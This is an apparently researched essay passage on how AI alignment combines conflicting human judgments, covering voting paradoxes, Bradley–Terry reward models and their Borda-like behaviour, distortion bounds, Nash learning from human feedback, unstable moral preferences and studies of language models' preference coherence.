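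Eckersley proposed giving an AI an uncertain objective instead. This could be a ranking with gaps or probabilities assigned to several complete rankings. The impossibility theorems then limit how confident the AI can be. By the same arithmetic that limits the majorities in a cycle, it can't be more than two thirds confident in all three judgments at once.

One objection to Eckersley's proposal is that an uncertain AI still has to act. If it gives each possible ranking a utility function and maximises their probability-weighted average, it is still maximising a single utility function. The AI would have to do something else to gain from the proposal, such as asking people to decide whenever its ranking has a gap. It would then need a way to handle their contradictory answers.

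### Standards for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that no single scale can measure everything people value. They think AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than the preferences of a user or of humanity as a whole. They also think the people with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards.

For example, the standards for an assistant that answers budget questions might require it to explain what each package costs and forbid it to campaign for any of them. The three groups in the budget cycle could all accept these standards, since none of them wants an assistant that campaigns for a rival package. They would still disagree about the budget, but voters and politicians, not the assistant, would have to resolve that.

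A sceptic could reply that negotiating standards is another collective decision. If the standards have several clauses, majorities could support each clause but reject the whole, as they can with propositions on a ballot. Somebody also has to decide who counts as having a stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that people only have to agree about one role at a time, and can accept the same standard for different reasons. That makes agreement easier to reach, but it may not last, because people may disagree later about how to apply the standard, as people who supported leaving the EU for different reasons disagreed about how to leave.

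Standards can also fail to cover a case. A rule against campaigning doesn't determine how the assistant should weigh a user's wishes if she asks which budget would be best for her. A rule that it should serve her interests would make it a trustee, with the problems that Fulay and his colleagues found.

The proposal also relies on people keeping the power to make the decisions an AI system leaves to them. An assistant that explains budgets can leave conflicts between people's preferences to parliament. But Yudkowsky was writing about an AI powerful enough to shape humanity's future, and Armstrong thinks such an AI would have to settle these conflicts somehow, even if nobody had told it how.

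## How AI training combines conflicting human judgments

Companies already combine conflicting judgments when they train chatbots on human feedback. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

1. A language model that has already learned to produce text writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, called an annotator, picks the better answer. The company collects many such comparisons from many annotators.
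3. Engineers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
4. They adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Annotators often disagree, but the reward model gives each answer only one score, so the third step aggregates their judgments, even if nobody chose it as an aggregation rule.

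### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Engineers fit the scores by minimising a total penalty. Each comparison adds log(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. If A leads by 1, an annotator who prefers A adds 0.31 to the total, and one who prefers B adds 1.31.

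These scores can't represent a majority cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. The formula also multiplies the odds, so if annotators prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, it predicts that they prefer A to C by four to one. In the budget cycle, they prefer C to A by two to one.

The best fit to that cycle gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every comparison. The scores would be the same if the annotators had chosen at random.

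### Why the scores follow Borda

Suppose five annotators judge three answers to a question about the budget, and each answer recommends a different package. The annotators have the same rankings as the five voters in the first Borda example, three of whom put Small State first and two of whom put Large State first. If every annotator compares every pair of answers, the fitted scores are 1.55 for Large State, 1.24 for Small State and 0 for Deficit.

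| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Small State over Large State | 60% | 42% |
| Small State over Deficit | 60% | 78% |
| Large State over Deficit | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers Small State to each of the other answers, but the reward model ranks Large State first. Small State's two actual percentages add up to 120, and Large State's add up to 140. Their predicted percentages have the same totals. Predicted and actual totals always match at the best fit, because if an answer's predicted wins fell short of its actual wins, raising its score would reduce the penalty. Answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the model ranks the answers by actual wins, which is the order of their Borda scores.

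*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for training on human feedback. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any pair of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

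Replacing the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this as a first step. It amounts to ranking answers by how many rivals they beat (the Copeland rule). With the five annotators, Small State would win under this rule.

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent of the total and each loses 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while each of the others gains 10. Including it would raise average utility by 1.2, but the reward model would learn to score answers higher without it.

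The paper also proves that the learned ranking matches average utility when people's departures from the average are like random noise, with the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because opinions about the grant vary with income. No method of fitting scores to anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, because people with very different strengths of feeling can make the same choices.

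### Which voting axioms training violates

The example of the five annotators shows that the standard method can reject an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose the language model wrote four versions of the Large State answer, and annotators split evenly between them. Small State would beat each version by three votes to two and get 15 points in total. Each version of Large State would get 14.5 points, including half of the votes in its comparison with each other version. Small State would now win, although nobody's opinion of the packages has changed.

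This matters because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, and a theorem showing that this keeps scores stable when near-copies are added. But using the fix requires someone to choose how to measure the similarity of two answers.

More surprisingly, the standard method can violate unanimity, the requirement that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get a higher score. This can happen because real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they rely on features that different answers share. If each answer's score could be set independently, the method would satisfy unanimity.

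Suppose a reward model scores answers only on detail and warmth. Of 100 annotators, 60 gain 3 units of utility from each unit of detail and lose 2 from each unit of warmth. The other 40 lose 2 from detail and gain 3 from warmth. They compare three pairs of answers:

- One answer has an extra unit of detail, and 60 annotators prefer it.
- One has an extra half-unit of warmth, and 40 prefer it.
- One has an extra hundredth of a unit of both, and all 100 prefer it.

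The best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.4 and warmth about −0.7. The third pair hardly affects the weights because its two answers are almost identical, so the answer everyone prefers gets the lower score.

Halpern and colleagues state a theorem by Luise Ge and others about Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods. If scores are weighted sums of fixed features, then for each method there is some set of answers and annotators for which the learned scores reverse a unanimous preference, even if every annotator has compared every pair. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

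In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that RLHF can be both strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, and unanimous, meaning only that if all annotators have identical preferences about everything, the model does what is best by those preferences. This seems to contradict two of these findings, but the unanimity result doesn't cover the example about detail and warmth, where the annotators agree about one pair and disagree about the others.

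The result on misreporting assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of fixed features, that the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, and that annotators always pick the answer they prefer. On average, everyone then fares exactly as well with the trained model as they would if each choice between two answers went to a randomly picked annotator, a procedure under which no annotator can gain by lying.

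Siththaranjan and colleagues, by contrast, warn that annotators may gain by misreporting, as voters can under the Borda score. The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that picks each answer with the probability the scores predict, while the Borda result applies to a model that always gives the highest-scoring of several answers. We should therefore expect less protection against lying the more strongly a company trains its model to favour high-scoring answers.

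### How far the result can fall below the best average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose. They divide the highest average utility that any model could achieve by the average utility the method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method could achieve as little as half of the best average utility.

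They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the company has unlimited comparisons. They also assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in their utilities multiplied by β. When β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99 per cent of the time. Someone who sees a difference of only 0.1 picks the better one 62 per cent of the time.

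If each annotator makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.5 when β is 5. So whatever rule the company uses, there is some population for which that rule achieves only about 40 per cent of the best average.

The bound rises with β, so the worst case gets worse as annotators become more reliable. This is because annotators' errors provide information about how strongly they feel. If they never made mistakes, a 60 to 40 split could mean that the majority cared a lot and the minority very little, or the reverse.

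Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the distortion of RLHF for large β is at least about β, which is twice the minimum possible, and at most some multiple of β². If a company limits how far the model can move, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. It has no upper limit if the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently.

These are worst cases, and real groups of annotators may be much easier to satisfy. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated that, among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, RLHF would leave some worse off than a model that chose between answers at random. So would the model with the highest total utility. The researchers could guarantee that nobody fell below a chosen level, but this lowered the average. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

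Asking annotators for more information can also help. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons from each annotator reveal the mix of preferences in the population. Engineers could then aim for their chosen balance between average utility and fairness.

### What equilibrium methods do with a cycle

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a reward model. The goal is a model whose answers annotators prefer at least half the time, on average, when compared with any other model's answers. In practice, engineers approximate this by training the model against versions of itself.

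When one answer beats every other by majority, the method always gives that answer, so the five annotators would get Small State. In the budget cycle it recommends each package a third of the time. This mixture averages 50 per cent support against always recommending any one package. If the alternative is Large State, for example, both recommend Large State a third of the time, which we count as 50 per cent support. A third of the time the mixture recommends Small State, which two thirds of annotators prefer to Large State, and a third of the time it recommends Deficit, which one third prefer to Large State.

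If the majorities in a three-way cycle differ in size, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the Minneapolis council election, Arab's margin over Gordon was by far the largest of the three, so the method would pick Worlobah 72 per cent of the time, Arab 23 per cent and Gordon 5 per cent. Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs would both set aside the narrowest majority, Worlobah's over Arab, and elect Arab.

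Gölz and colleagues proved that when β is large, Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2, the lowest possible when each annotator makes one comparison. It keeps this guarantee when the company limits how far the model can move from the original. Adding exact copies of an answer does not affect Nash learning, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can.

None of this resolves the conflict behind a cycle. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question about the budget may get different recommendations. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, which gives many answers, but a government adopts one budget at a time.

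### Judgments that change over time

Annotators don't always agree with themselves, either. In Keswani, Cousins and colleagues' *Moral Change or Noise?*, people chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years of life gained, number of children and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices each. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

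For each repeated choice, the researchers counted how often a person departed from the answer they gave most often. The average ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, and was higher when the choice involved more trade-offs. These figures may overstate how consistent people are, because even someone tossing a coin six to ten times would depart from their own more common answer only about 34 to 38 per cent of the time.

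*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 82 people. On controversial choices, people departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. In the 82-person study, they almost never did so on choices where nearly everyone agreed.

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's choices, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore changes due to tiredness or inattention. To look for different kinds of change, they fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then split people at the median twice, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their fitted models were.

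| | Steadier model | Less steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later choices the better guide, or they may have got tired and started taking shortcuts, which would favor the earlier ones. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

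The choices of the 153 people who were less steady on both measures were the hardest to predict. When the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest group. For most starting sessions, its predictions for this group also got worse over time.

Standard reward models treat a person who changes her mind the same way as two people who disagree. If an annotator prefers one answer on Monday and the other on Friday, her two judgments enter the data as separate votes, and fitting the model combines them by Borda score. The same would happen to the judgments of the university teacher whose favourite meeting place depended on where she had just taught.

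### Whether language models have coherent preferences

A trained language model can also answer questions about what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of one-line outcomes from a set of 500 and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a coffee mug to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, much as engineers fit a reward model.

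Models that did better on a test of general knowledge had more coherent preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Their utilities for gambles also came closer to the expected utility of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

Researchers have also trained a small language model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which language models played citizens with profiles based on American census data. After training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 79.6 per cent of test questions, up from 41.7 per cent. This shows that training can move a model towards a chosen set of preferences, but we don't know whether real citizens would have chosen the same ones.

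Some later work supports the basic finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. It also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), another study found that offering models outcomes they preferred had no reliable effect on the quality of their work.

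Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test of coherence. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, a medical outcome could range from relieving a mild symptom to curing a fatal disease. They then compared each version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same outcome.

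Across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5 per cent of the series on average. When asked to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. Without step-by-step reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25, 54 and 41 per cent. Reasoning raised all three scores.

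A single small dip makes a series fail this test, but most of the series did rise overall, so low scores don't show that models choose at random. A model can also score high while ignoring the difference between the seven versions, because choosing them all equally often counts as a pass.

People also use language models to estimate what someone else wants, for example how much a customer would pay for each of two products. The difference between the two amounts should equal the payment that would make the customer indifferent to swapping one product for the other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such estimates. An AI system that relies on them could therefore attribute incoherent preferences to a person whose preferences are coherent.

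### Answers to prompts and whole worlds

Even a reward model that predicted every annotator perfectly wouldn't contain a ranking of possible worlds. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts their choices from the difference between those answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged. So the comparisons give no evidence about whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

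Contradictory wishes can survive training when annotators judge answers about each one separately. Suppose three prompts ask whether the government should lower taxes, provide more services and balance the budget. If most annotators prefer a supportive answer each time, the trained model will support all three. This matches their judgments, but nobody asked them to choose a budget. A prompt that listed whole budgets would help, but annotators might still prefer an answer because it was clearer or more polite.

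The questions in *Utility Engineering* come closer, because they are about states of the world. But each outcome is a single line that leaves almost everything else open, so a model's preference also depends on what else it predicts would come with that outcome. Mazeika and colleagues found this in the larger models, where the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to an average over the possible candidates, weighted by their chances.

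Under Jeffrey's formula, a coherent person should value a proposition at the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. A model's utilities for single outcomes therefore don't determine a ranking of packages, and neither do a voter's opinions on single issues.
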